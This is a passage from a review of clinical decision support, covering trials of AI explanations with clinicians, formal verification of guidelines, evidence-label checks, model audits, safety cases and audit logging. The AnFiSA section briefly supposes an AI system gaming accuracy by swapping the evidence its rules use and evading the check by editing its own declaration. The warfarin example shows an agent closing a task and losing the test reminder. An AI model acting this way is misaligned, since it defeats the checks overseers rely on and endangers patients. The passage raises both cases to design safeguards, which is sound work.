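Accuracy was almost the same in both groups, but people who saw the full explanation accepted more wrong suggestions, while those who saw the shorter one rejected more correct ones. One participant accepted a diagnosis after saying, "The system knows more than me." With only seven people, the differences could easily be due to chance, and the researchers did no statistical tests. The study is more useful for showing how explanations can persuade. Some participants took the list of facts as proof that the software contained up-to-date medical knowledge, although the researchers had written the diagnoses and explanations themselves.

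In *Investigating Clinicians' Intentions and Influencing Factors*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 247 clinicians at three hospitals in Shanghai. Perceived risk predicted the clinicians' intention to use a diagnostic system more strongly than expected benefit did. This finding may help a hospital encourage clinicians to use a system, but a survey of intentions doesn't show whether they will use it well.

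### Reasoning and citations from language models

Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The outputs included any mistakes the model had made.

| Output shown | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
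|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a brief reason | 65% for the first | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists in that group also did significantly better than those who saw a single diagnosis, by 7.2 points.

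Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists with step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw one diagnosis. But when the model's diagnosis was right and its explanation was wrong, radiologists with step-by-step reasoning followed the diagnosis 94.0% of the time, compared with 81.2% for those who saw one diagnosis. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from agreeing more often with a model that was usually right and, on its own, more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists.

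The model was also more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, so the doctors in that group got better advice. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnoses and explanations were correct. They found no significant advantage when they kept only cases in which all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, but excluding the other cases made the comparison less likely to detect one. The experiment is good evidence that the format of the output matters, and weaker evidence that reading the reasoning makes doctors better at catching mistakes.

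The result for the list of five diagnoses is surprising, because doctors commonly use such lists to avoid settling on one disease too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five may look complete and lead doctors to stop thinking of other possibilities. They add that a list might work better with a more accurate model than GPT-4, which was already several years old when they published the study.

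Chanda and colleagues studied citations instead of reasoning. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers questions with links to its sources. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones.

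Chanda and colleagues then looked separately at cases where CORA could have corrected a doctor and cases where it could have misled one.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

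The doctors were reasonable to pay attention to the sources. When most of the doctors rating a question thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer, the answer was correct 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But a source that seems to support a wrong answer is especially dangerous, because a doctor who has checked the answer feels entitled to rely on it.

The study does not establish that the citations caused these differences. The researchers did not randomly choose which answers had convincing sources, and doctors who already found an answer plausible may have been more likely to judge its sources supportive. Every doctor saw citations, so the 11.8-point improvement is the effect of the whole system. A group that saw CORA's answers without sources would have shown how much the sources added.

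### Explanations of medical images

Image explanations have given less encouraging results. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that tested whether such explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. The researchers randomly assigned 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see AI predictions with or without image explanations. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused sudden breathing failure in invented patients. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from one the researchers had deliberately biased. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

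| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations of the biased model reduced the harm by only about two points, a difference that could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a small additional harm to a benefit of about seven points, which would still not have fully offset the harm.

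The explanations had shown that something was wrong with the model. In some cases they highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which is irrelevant to the cause of breathing failure. But the clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient, and most apparently did not realise what the highlighted areas revealed about the model. Warning signs in an explanation are therefore much less useful to clinicians who have not been taught to recognise them.

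A team led from Johns Hopkins University compared two kinds of explanation for chest X-rays. It randomly assigned 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to see either a box around the important area of the X-ray or a typical example of the suggested disease from another patient. Three radiologists on the team prepared the explanations, so the experiment tested how doctors respond to good explanations, not whether software can produce them.

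When the advice was correct, doctors who saw the boxes were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw examples. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, and the difference was not significant. Doctors who saw boxes also accepted advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. The boxes probably helped partly by making doctors more willing to agree, as in the invented example with the better system. Every doctor saw some explanation, so the experiment does not show whether either kind was better than none.

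In another experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with both the prediction and a heat map. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, reports that their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with both. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

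### Treatment decisions in intensive care

Treatment is harder to study because experts often disagree about what is correct. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to set doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw some patients with no advice, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with an AI recommendation, and some with an AI recommendation and a list of the data that had influenced it most.

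Explanations did not increase the influence of the AI's recommendation. It changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 mL an hour without an explanation and 85 mL an hour with one, compared with the doses doctors chose without advice. The doctors took about the same time over each case in all four conditions. They may have found the recommendation persuasive enough on its own, or paid little attention to the explanation. Several commented that the listed data did not make sense physiologically.

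This experiment measured influence, not whether the doctors chose better doses. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the advice, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* reports that doctors in a simulated intensive care unit looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, which suggests they had noticed a possible problem. However, they did not look more at the explanations when the recommendation was unsafe.

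A more recent experiment, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), did assess the quality of treatment decisions. The researchers first tested an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall, but it did significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex decisions and one of three types of advice. Each type left the physicians a different amount of the reasoning to do themselves.

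Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions. They would have done so in only 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendation. Physicians who received less prescriptive advice, which was meant to leave them more room to think, chose the best treatment in 42.9%. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a weak recommendation made physicians reconsider their own assessment.

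This finding does not necessarily contradict the experiment with biased predictions, in which bad advice clearly harmed accuracy. The comparison with 31.8% shows only that physicians did not simply obey the system. Whether the advice helped them also depends on what they would have chosen without it. The doctors in the sepsis experiment were also specialists working in their own field, so they may have found it easier to notice a poor recommendation.

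### Why the results conflict

#### Expertise

Experienced clinicians often resist wrong advice better than inexperienced ones, but it can still mislead them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from about 80% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

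Explanations may widen this difference. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues gave lay people and primary care doctors advice about skin conditions, along with explanations. The lay people showed more automation bias, while experienced doctors resisted wrong advice better. Yet Nagendran and colleagues found no clear link between years of experience and how closely doctors followed the AI. Experience may have mattered less in their experiment because even senior specialists disagree about the right dose.

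#### Whether the reader can check the reasoning

Two experiments outside medicine had conflicting results on whether explanations from language models improve decisions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the US law school admission test and advice from a model that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the model's answer scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its explanation scored 72.5%. The explanations led people to agree more with correct answers and to answer correctly more often when the model was wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones, and average accuracy did not improve.

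One plausible reason is that a law school question contains everything a reader needs to find a mistake in an argument about it. A prediction about an uncertain event is much harder to check, even if the reasoning sounds good. Medical tasks vary in the same way. A radiologist can check the scan for a shadow the system describes, but a doctor cannot confirm by examining a patient that a particular blood pressure added four points to a risk score.

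This would also explain why short reasons could help the nurses using the asthma system. They knew the patient's symptoms and breath test result, so they could check whether the software had taken both into account. The same explanation does not fully account for the results with image explanations, because clinicians could see that the highlighted area was bone but also needed to know that highlighted bone was a sign of a faulty model.

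#### Time pressure

Most of these experiments gave participants more time than a busy ward would. Spitzer and colleagues set no maximum time per case and required radiologists to spend at least ten seconds on each. Their step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, which most people need more than half a minute to read. A radiologist with a long list of scans might read only the diagnosis and lose any benefit from the explanation.

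Time pressure could also make explanations more harmful. A hurried doctor who glances at a citation or a box on an X-ray may take its presence as a sign that the system's advice is good, and accept the advice faster without checking it. Researchers could test this by randomly varying the time limit as well as the explanation. Until they do, results from unhurried participants may not apply to alerts that appear while a doctor is ordering a drug.

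#### Vignettes

Nearly all the experiments used vignettes, which are short written cases, so participants could not examine the patient or follow them over time. Vignettes let researchers give everyone the same patient and control when the advice is wrong, but they also remove information that might expose an error. A doctor at the bedside can ask another question, repeat a test or notice that the patient looks worse than the numbers suggest.

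A realistic simulation gives doctors some of the information that a written case leaves out. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors assessed simulated patients and prescribed treatment before and after seeing an AI recommendation. They changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%), so AI advice still influenced their decisions outside a written case.

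Vignettes also often contain far more wrong advice than a hospital would tolerate. The system in Bussone's study was wrong in half the cases, and the Johns Hopkins team gave each physician wrong advice in two cases out of eight. Frequent errors could make participants more wary, so they resist bad advice better than they would in practice. Users of a system that is right 98 times in 100 get little experience of spotting mistakes and have many reasons to stop looking for them. On the other hand, participants know that no real patient will suffer, so they may check less carefully than they would at work. It is hard to know which effect is stronger.

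### Uncertainty, missing inputs and assumptions

Researchers have tested showing clinicians a system's reasons much more directly than showing them other information. A few experiments displayed the system's confidence, but most do not establish whether an accurate estimate of uncertainty would help.

In Bussone's study, participants agreed with 21 of 26 suggestions shown with a high confidence percentage and 18 of 26 shown with a low one. The researchers had made up the percentages, and wrong suggestions were as likely to have a high one as correct suggestions were, so participants lost nothing by mostly ignoring the percentages. They also asked for help interpreting the system's confidence, so a bare percentage may not have meant much to them.

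The Johns Hopkins experiment also used random confidence figures, between 65% and 94%. When the advice was correct, boxes helped radiologists more than examples did only if the stated confidence was low, and helped other physicians more only if it was high. Radiologists may have used the box to check a doubtful suggestion, while less expert readers may have relied on it only when the stated confidence was high, but the experiment did not test this explanation. The results suggest that the same display can affect specialists and non-specialists differently.

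Accurate probabilities may also fail to help people who do not know how to use them. In the experiment with law school questions, people who saw the model's probabilities scored 47.0%, about the same as those who saw only its answer. The list of five diagnoses in the radiology experiment also showed the model's uncertainty, but it made radiologists more likely to follow a wrong first suggestion.

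Other kinds of information look promising but need testing. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, researchers showed critical care clinicians several kinds of information about patients with sepsis. Learning that most peers had chosen a particular treatment led many clinicians to question their first choice. Pointing out unusual features of the patient then helped them revise their assessment. Clinicians found the AI irritating when it intervened in decisions they considered routine. The researchers propose a later experiment to measure how these displays affect decisions.

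None of the experiments described here randomly assigned clinicians to see or not see a list of the missing inputs and the values the software had assumed. Such a list might work better than a heat map, because a doctor can often check a missing or outdated value against what she knows about the patient, without understanding the model.

Showing clinicians a model's assumptions could still fail to improve their decisions. A model with 80 inputs might have 20 missing values for every patient, most of them unimportant, and doctors would soon learn to ignore the list. The clinicians who saw bone highlighted on a chest X-ray also had relevant information and mostly did not act on it. A useful display would probably have to show only the assumptions that could change the advice, and the software would have to identify them.

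Researchers could test this by randomly assigning doctors to see the enoxaparin alert's dosing advice alone, with its reasons, or with a note that the advice assumes steady kidney function and that lists the last two creatinine results (0.8 and 1.4, for example). Creatinine would be rising in some cases, making the advice wrong, and stable in others, making it right. The note would be worth adding if doctors who saw it rejected more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice.

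## How can a system's logic be checked before it is used?

A doctor with one patient and little time can't easily find a fault in the software's logic. A developer or hospital can look for faults before the system is used, by testing it on invented patients or old records. If the logic is written as rules, software can search for every case in which the rules break a stated requirement. A learned model has no such rules to search, so people have to test it on examples and look for patterns in its mistakes.

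### Proving a property of a guideline

Suppose a hospital has a guideline for blood clots with three instructions: measure creatinine when the patient arrives, choose the enoxaparin dose from the result, and give the first dose at once if the patient arrives at night. The hospital wants to be sure that nobody receives enoxaparin before someone has checked her kidney function. Temporal logic, which describes the order of events, can express this requirement:

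G (dose given → P kidney function checked)

G means "now and always in the future" and P means "at some time in the past". A program then looks for a sequence of events that breaks the requirement, and finds one in which a patient arrives at night, receives a dose and gets her creatinine result an hour later. The hospital can change the guideline or decide that the exception is worth the risk.

Programs can check a system's logic in two main ways. A model checker searches every state that a finite model can reach, as *Verifiable biology* explains. A theorem prover derives the requirement from the guideline by logical steps. This can cover any number of cases at once, but the prover often needs a person to guide it.

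Protocure, a European research project, used a theorem prover to check two published medical protocols, one for jaundice in newborns and one for type 2 diabetes. The project started from the idea that a protocol resembles a computer program (*Project objectives*). The team first rewrote each protocol in Asbru, a formal language for medical plans, and then translated the result for the prover (ten Teije, Marcos and colleagues, 2006, *Improving medical protocols by formal methods*). The ten pages on jaundice became about 40 linked plans.

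Rewriting the protocols exposed 17 problems in the jaundice protocol and 44 in the diabetes one, before anyone tried to prove anything about them. In 48 of the 61, information was missing or insufficient. For example, the jaundice protocol listed a "rapid" rise in bilirubin as a warning sign but did not define "rapid". The protocol was also meant only for healthy newborns, which by its definition excluded babies who were jaundiced in their first 24 hours, yet it included instructions for testing those babies. Three medical experts reviewed a selection of the problems. They considered most of those in the jaundice protocol clinically minor, but about half of those in the diabetes protocol very serious.

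The team then tried to prove that the jaundice protocol met a quality standard from another organisation. Under this standard, doctors should measure bilirubin no more than once after stopping phototherapy, a treatment with light. The proof failed and led to a counterexample. A baby could have phototherapy once and then stay under observation for more than 24 hours, and because the protocol requires a measurement every 12 to 24 hours, the baby would be tested twice.

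The proof succeeded only when the researchers added three assumptions: bilirubin is normal when phototherapy stops, observation lasts less than 24 hours, and bilirubin is still normal afterwards. Medical experts confirmed that these hold for most newborns. Stating these assumptions makes clear when the protocol meets the standard and when it might not. The proof does not establish that one test is enough, and a baby who needs longer observation may well need a second test.

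Another successful proof is easy to over-interpret. The prover confirmed, in more than a thousand automatic steps, that bilirubin falls by at least 1 mg/dL within four to six hours during intensive phototherapy. But the plan already contained an instruction to abandon the treatment if bilirubin did not fall, so the proof was about the plan's instructions and provided no evidence that phototherapy works.

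Requirements can also be general. *Checking the Quality of Clinical Guidelines using Automated Reasoning Tools* (Hommersom, Lucas and van Bommel, 2008) examines whether a diabetes guideline ever prescribes a redundant drug or a treatment less effective than an available alternative. The guideline's text was not enough for this, because a program cannot recognise a redundant drug without information about what each drug does in the body. The researchers had to add that information from medical textbooks, so the check depends on it as well as on the guideline.

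### Finding conflicts between guidelines

Protocure's formalisation and proofs took more than a person-year and needed experts in medicine, knowledge engineering and formal logic. Language models might reduce this work by translating guidelines into logic. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, used one to turn 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, into logical rules. A separate program, the Z3 solver, then searched for pairs of rules that could give the same patient contradictory advice.

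An expert checked 565 translated rules and found 80.1% correct. The most common error was lost context. For example, a recommendation from a section headed "Treatment for type 2 diabetes" could lose the condition that the patient has diabetes, so that the rule applied to everyone. A solver cannot detect this error, because it derives valid conclusions from whatever rules it is given.

After people had corrected the errors, the solver found only 37 pairs of rules that gave opposing advice for exactly the same patients, but 2,442 pairs that conflicted only where two groups of patients overlapped. For instance, one rule might recommend the drug to protect the kidneys in chronic kidney disease, while another advises against it in patients with low blood pressure. Each rule is reasonable alone, and they conflict only when a patient has both conditions. Doctors would still have to decide which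 rule should take priority in each of the 2,442 pairs, which is a lot of decisions for one class of drugs.

In a test on 226 pairs of rules, the pipeline without human corrections detected conflicts with an F1 score of 0.861, compared with 0.298 for GPT-5 alone. F1 combines the share of conflicts found with the share of reported conflicts that are real. The comparison favours the pipeline because Xie and Du built the test from the pipeline's output. Clinical experts corrected the pairs it had misclassified, but the test probably left out conflicts it had overlooked.

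No automatic method of converting guidelines into executable models is widely used yet, according to *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026). The logic in guidelines can also be used to correct a language model's answers. VerClin, the system in *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (2026), does this with constraints taken from guidelines, and it improved adherence to the guidelines on public benchmarks.

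Clinicians also need to be able to read what the software has checked. At the *2024 MCBK North American chapter meeting*, Mercer, Pierson and Butler presented a tool that translates a workflow diagram for a model checker and marks any flaws on the original diagram. Testing the rules on real cases can reveal translation errors that a proof would miss. In *Designing an automated clinical decision support system to match clinical practice guidelines*, specialists compared an opioid program's recommendations with patients' records and their own assessments, and reported errors such as a miscoded diagnosis.

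### Rejecting the wrong kind of evidence

A rule can be consistent with every other rule and still rely on unsuitable evidence. Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages*, describe a check for this in AnFiSA, a program that helps geneticists find the DNA variants that might explain a patient's disease. A meta-predicate is a statement about the kind of evidence a rule may use. The check has four steps:

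1. Experts label each of more than 100 possible inputs by purpose, knowledge domain, scale and method. A variant's frequency in a population database, for example, is evidence (purpose) from population genetics (domain) about a single variant (scale), obtained by statistics (method).
2. The author of a rule declares which labels its evidence should have.
3. When someone loads the rules, the software compares each declaration with the labels of the inputs that the rule actually uses.
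4. If no input has a declared label, the software rejects the rule and reports the mismatch. No patient data have been processed at this point.

In one example, a rule is declared as using human genetics evidence about a single variant. Its only input is pLI, a measure of how poorly a gene tolerates damage. The experts have labelled pLI as population genetics evidence about a whole gene, so the software rejects the rule for a mismatch in both evidence type and scope.

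The same check applies to rules written by AI. For example, an AI system might improve accuracy on its training data by replacing a record of disease in patients with a computer's prediction that a variant is harmful. If the original declaration requires clinical evidence, the new rule fails the check. The check does not protect against such changes if the AI system can also edit the declaration.

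#### One variant's path through the rules

AnFiSA applies its rules in order, and the first rule that matches a variant determines what happens to it. Bouzinier and colleagues followed one variant, in the OBSCN gene, through a set of rules that selected 55 of about 5.6 million variants in a public benchmark. The table summarizes that variant's path.

| Test | Action if true | Result |
|---|---|---|
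| The reading is of poor quality, or the DNA region is repetitive | Reject | False |
| Specialised software identified it as a new mutation or a change in the number of copies | Select | False |
| It is common, or the population database contains people with no other version of it | Reject | False |
| It lies outside the coding parts of genes and is unlikely to affect how they are read | Reject | False |
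| Reliable sources classify it as benign | Reject | False |
| The patient has it on both copies of the gene, or it fits X-linked inheritance | Select | False |
| It is compound heterozygous | Select | True |

Compound heterozygous means the patient's two copies of the gene carry different variants, so both copies may be faulty. A geneticist can see that this last rule selected the variant and that none of the earlier filters had removed it. She can also see that no step found direct evidence that the variant causes disease, so she still has to investigate whether it does.

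#### What the labels cannot catch

A rule passes if each label it declares matches at least one of its inputs. The software would therefore accept a rule that declares population evidence about a single variant but uses pLI as well as the variant's frequency. Bouzinier and colleagues chose this lenient test because some legitimate rules mix kinds of evidence, and a stricter test would reject too many of them.

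The labels also depend on judgement. The researchers label the method behind the population frequencies as experimental in the variant's trace but as statistical in their list of examples. A rule that requires statistical evidence would pass only with the second label. Even with perfect labels, the software would accept a rule that excluded variants above a frequency of 10% when its author meant 1%, because both rules use the same kind of evidence.

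Bouzinier and colleagues demonstrated this approach in a genomics testbed, without a live clinical trial, and nobody has yet compared error rates with and without the check. In principle, it could also work outside genomics. If the developers of the care management algorithm had labelled medical costs as financial data and declared that the score required evidence of health needs, the mismatch would have been obvious, although they would first have had to notice that the distinction between costs and needs mattered.

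### Auditing learned models

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues, 2022) proposes a procedure for finding a learned model's weaknesses. Auditors establish what the model is for, how it fits into care and what could go wrong, then test it where failure seems most likely or most harmful.

Failure mode and effects analysis, a method from engineering, helps teams decide where to look for problems. A team lists each step in using the system, how that step could fail and the possible causes. *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* applied this method to software that plans radiotherapy for cervical cancer. Three physicists scored each cause from 1 to 10 for how likely it was, how severe the result would be and how likely it was to go unnoticed. Before the scoring, physicists from four centres in South Africa and Botswana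 who expected to use the software checked that the list suited their clinics.

Teams commonly multiply the three scores. Suppose a model looks for hip fractures on X-rays. A metal implant that hides a fracture might score 4 for likelihood, 8 for severity and 6 for going unnoticed, giving a product of 192. A server failure might score 6, 4 and 1, giving 24, because everyone notices when no result appears. The auditors would test the model on X-rays with implants first. The scores are opinions, however, and a team cannot score a failure nobody has thought of. A team can look for such gaps by comparing the analysis with a hospital's incident reports, as Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) did in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*.

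Subgroup testing measures performance separately for different kinds of patients. Suppose the hip model finds 970 of 980 fractures in ordinary bone but only 10 of 20 in bone deformed by disease. Its overall detection rate of 98% hides the fact that it misses half the fractures in deformed bone. With only 20 such cases, the true detection rate for deformed bone could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, so the auditors would need more X-rays of these fractures to estimate it precisely.

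In 2022, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. They found that it made more errors when bones were abnormal, for example because of Paget's disease, and that the threshold that worked at the first hospital performed differently at another. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* sets out a plan to review randomised trials and count how many report subgroup and error analyses.

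#### Shortcuts in images

Subgroup tests work only for groups that somebody has thought to define. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee looked for unknown problems in models that recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Researchers had trained many such models, often taking the images of infected patients from one collection and those of other patients from another, so a model could succeed by recognising the collection. Testing it on more images from the same two collections would not reveal this, because the shortcut would still work.

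DeGrave and colleagues trained models in this way and found that the models did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. To find out why, the researchers used heat maps and a second network that altered an X-ray to resemble those from the other group. This network changed the lungs, but it also changed text markers at the edge of the image and the position of the patient's shoulders, neither of which is a sign of COVID-19.

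In 2023 DeGrave and another team used altered images to audit five models that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless marks that resemble it. Software changed each photograph just enough to change the model's answer, and dermatologists described the differences. The models relied partly on pigment patterns, as dermatologists do, but also on the texture of the surrounding skin and the photograph's colour balance.

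Altered images are more informative than heat maps because they show what changed as well as where. They still need careful interpretation, since the software may change several features together and dermatologists can describe only the differences they notice. This kind of audit can prove that a shortcut exists, but not that it is the only one.

#### Tests of agents

Newer tests examine agents, which carry out a series of actions instead of giving one answer. Liu and Liu (2026) cite two of these tests in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*. On PhysicianBench, a set of 100 long tasks in electronic health records, the best agent succeeded at 46%. On PatientAgentBench, agents completed 93% to 100% of their tasks but scored between 32% and 88% on the quality of their triage, which is the judgement of how urgently a patient needs care. A hospital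 that checked only task completion would have missed the problems with triage, which are more serious.

### Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

Proofs, audits and trials each provide part of the evidence needed to decide whether to use a system. A safety case combines them in a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes it as a document that developers write, and quotes the Health Foundation's view that writing one "helps expose existing implicit assumptions".

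A short safety case for the enoxaparin alert might claim that the alert is acceptably safe for adults on general wards. The evidence in this example is invented.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The rule contains the right dose | A pharmacist compared it with the current US label | The label suits this hospital's patients |
| 2. The software applies the rule correctly | The installed alert gave the right result for 200 test patients, including some with clearances just above and below 30 | Real orders use the same drug and laboratory codes as the test orders |
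| 3. The remaining risk is acceptable | Reviewers found few past patients for whom the advice would have been wrong | Future patients' creatinine will be as steady as these patients' was |

A reviewer who knows about kidney injury would object to the third assumption, because the alert can miss patients whose creatinine is rising. The hospital could add a warning about rising creatinine, but it would then need evidence that the warning works. It could instead narrow the claim to patients with stable kidney function, in which case it would need a way to stop the alert from reassuring doctors about everyone else.

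Fox and Thomson (2003), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, proposed safety cases for such systems. They pointed out that a system can work exactly as intended and still give bad advice, for instance to a patient with an unusual combination of diseases. Their plan began with a brief hazard analysis that assigned the system to one of four levels. At level 1, its advice could cause serious, avoidable harm, for example by recommending a contraindicated drug. At level 2, it might overlook a condition that needed treatment, and at level 3 it might fail to anticipate later problems. Level 4 was for systems that could not affect illness or death in any identifiable way.

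Fox and Thomson wanted the amount of checking to match the risk, because formal verification is expensive and few people have the skills for it. They recommended a safety case wherever the analysis found a significant risk to patients, with a summary that users could open in the program. They also wanted an independent person to approve the software. This matters because developers arguing for the safety of their own product may choose favourable evidence without meaning to.

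#### Systems that act without approval

The argument has to cover more when software can act on its advice. Jia, Evans and Porter (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose letting AI handle some cases alone if they meet set criteria. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, distinguish five levels of autonomy:

- A0: the system provides information.
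- A1: it gives advice.
- A2: it prepares an action, such as an order, and a person approves it for that patient.
- A3: it acts within set limits without approval for each patient.
- A4: it manages care and adapts as it goes.

The levels apply to individual tasks, so one program could be at A1 when it suggests a drug and at A3 when it reschedules a blood test. An "autonomy safety case" for each task would connect the system's authority to evidence from the place where it operates and state the remaining risks.

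Liu and Liu's paper on recoverability shows why checking each action separately may not be enough. A patient taking warfarin, a blood thinner, is travelling when a routine clotting test is due. An agent postpones the test, continues the usual dose, reports that the last result was fine and closes the task. Each step may be reasonable, but closing the task could remove the only reminder of the test. A safety case for this agent would have to cover what it may do, who keeps track of unfinished tasks, who can take over in time, and how the hospital will keep collecting evidence. Each part would include its assumptions and the conditions for reviewing them. Nobody has yet tested whether this approach makes patients safer.

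### When practice or data change

Every check before use applies to a particular version of the software, the guideline and the hospital's data. According to Protocure's *Project objectives*, guideline authors typically revised their documents only every five years, although medical knowledge changed faster. A proof that software follows a guideline remains valid even when the guideline is out of date. An image model can begin to fail when a hospital buys a new scanner, even if the model itself has not changed.

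A good safety case helps with changes that people know about. If it includes the assumption that laboratory codes stay the same, staff who plan to change the codes have a reason to run the test patients again first. Proofs and checks of labels are also easy to repeat once someone has written the rules in a formal language, whereas a new subgroup test may require hundreds of new cases.

Gradual changes are harder to detect because there is no obvious time to repeat the tests. Doctors may start ordering a blood test for healthier patients, so a missing result no longer means what it did in the model's training data. Or the doctor who was supposed to take over from an agent may end up with so many other duties that she can no longer respond in time. Hospitals can detect such changes only by monitoring the system in use, which requires records of the advice it gave and what happened next.

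## How can a recommendation be reconstructed and checked afterwards?

Suppose the enoxaparin alert in the first example used an out-of-date weight of 60 kg. The doctor accepts the alert's advice to give 60 mg once a day instead of twice. That afternoon a nurse weighs the patient and replaces the old figure with 75 kg, but nobody reviews the dose. A week later, part of the clot in the patient's leg breaks off and travels to her lungs.

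An investigator who opens her record a month later finds a weight of 75 kg and calculates a clearance of 37 mL/min. At that level she should have received 75 mg twice a day, or 150 mg in total, but she received only 60 mg. The investigator can't tell from the current record why the system gave the advice it did at the time, because the record no longer contains the weight the system used.

### What the system must have stored

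| Investigator's question | What the system must have stored | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| What data did it use? | Each value as it then stood, with its date and source | Creatinine 1.5 mg/dL from that morning; weight 60 kg |
| What was missing? | Each missing value and what the system used instead | No weight from this admission, so it used one from two years earlier |
| What knowledge did it apply? | The versions of the rules, model and software | Kidney dosing rule, version 12 |
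| How did it reach the advice? | The rule or score, with intermediate results | Clearance 29 mL/min, below the limit of 30 |
| What did it reject? | The other options and the reason against each | 60 mg twice a day, because of the low clearance |
| What did the doctor see? | The exact message and when it appeared | The proposed dose and the clearance, but not the date of the weight |
| What did the doctor do? | Acceptance, override or change, with any reason given | Accepted the dose a minute later |

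With these entries, the investigator can find the fault in a few minutes. The rule worked correctly but used an old weight, and the message left out the date that might have made the doctor suspicious.

The system also needs to keep a record when it gives no advice. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose a standard record called MedLog, whose nine fields include the model's version, its inputs, its outputs, the user's feedback and the patient's outcome. They tried it in four places. An intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, logged every prediction of a model called BEACON, which estimates the risk of circulatory or respiratory failure every five minutes. In Ho Chi Minh City, a system that monitors patients with tetanus created a record only when the predicted probability of severe disease passed 50%. If a patient deteriorated without a warning,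 an investigator in Bern could look up the risk score from five minutes earlier, but one in Ho Chi Minh City would find no MedLog record.

### Provenance graphs

Unlike a list of stored values, a provenance graph shows which value led to which conclusion, because it links each item to whatever produced it. The usual format is PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard with three kinds of node. An entity is a piece of data in one fixed state, an activity is a process that uses or produces entities, and an agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for either.

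The links point backwards in time, from the advice to its origins:

advice: 60 mg once a day → *was generated by* → dose check → *used* → clearance: 29 mL/min → *was generated by* → clearance calculation → *used* → creatinine: 1.5 mg/dL → *was generated by* → blood test → *was associated with* → hospital laboratory

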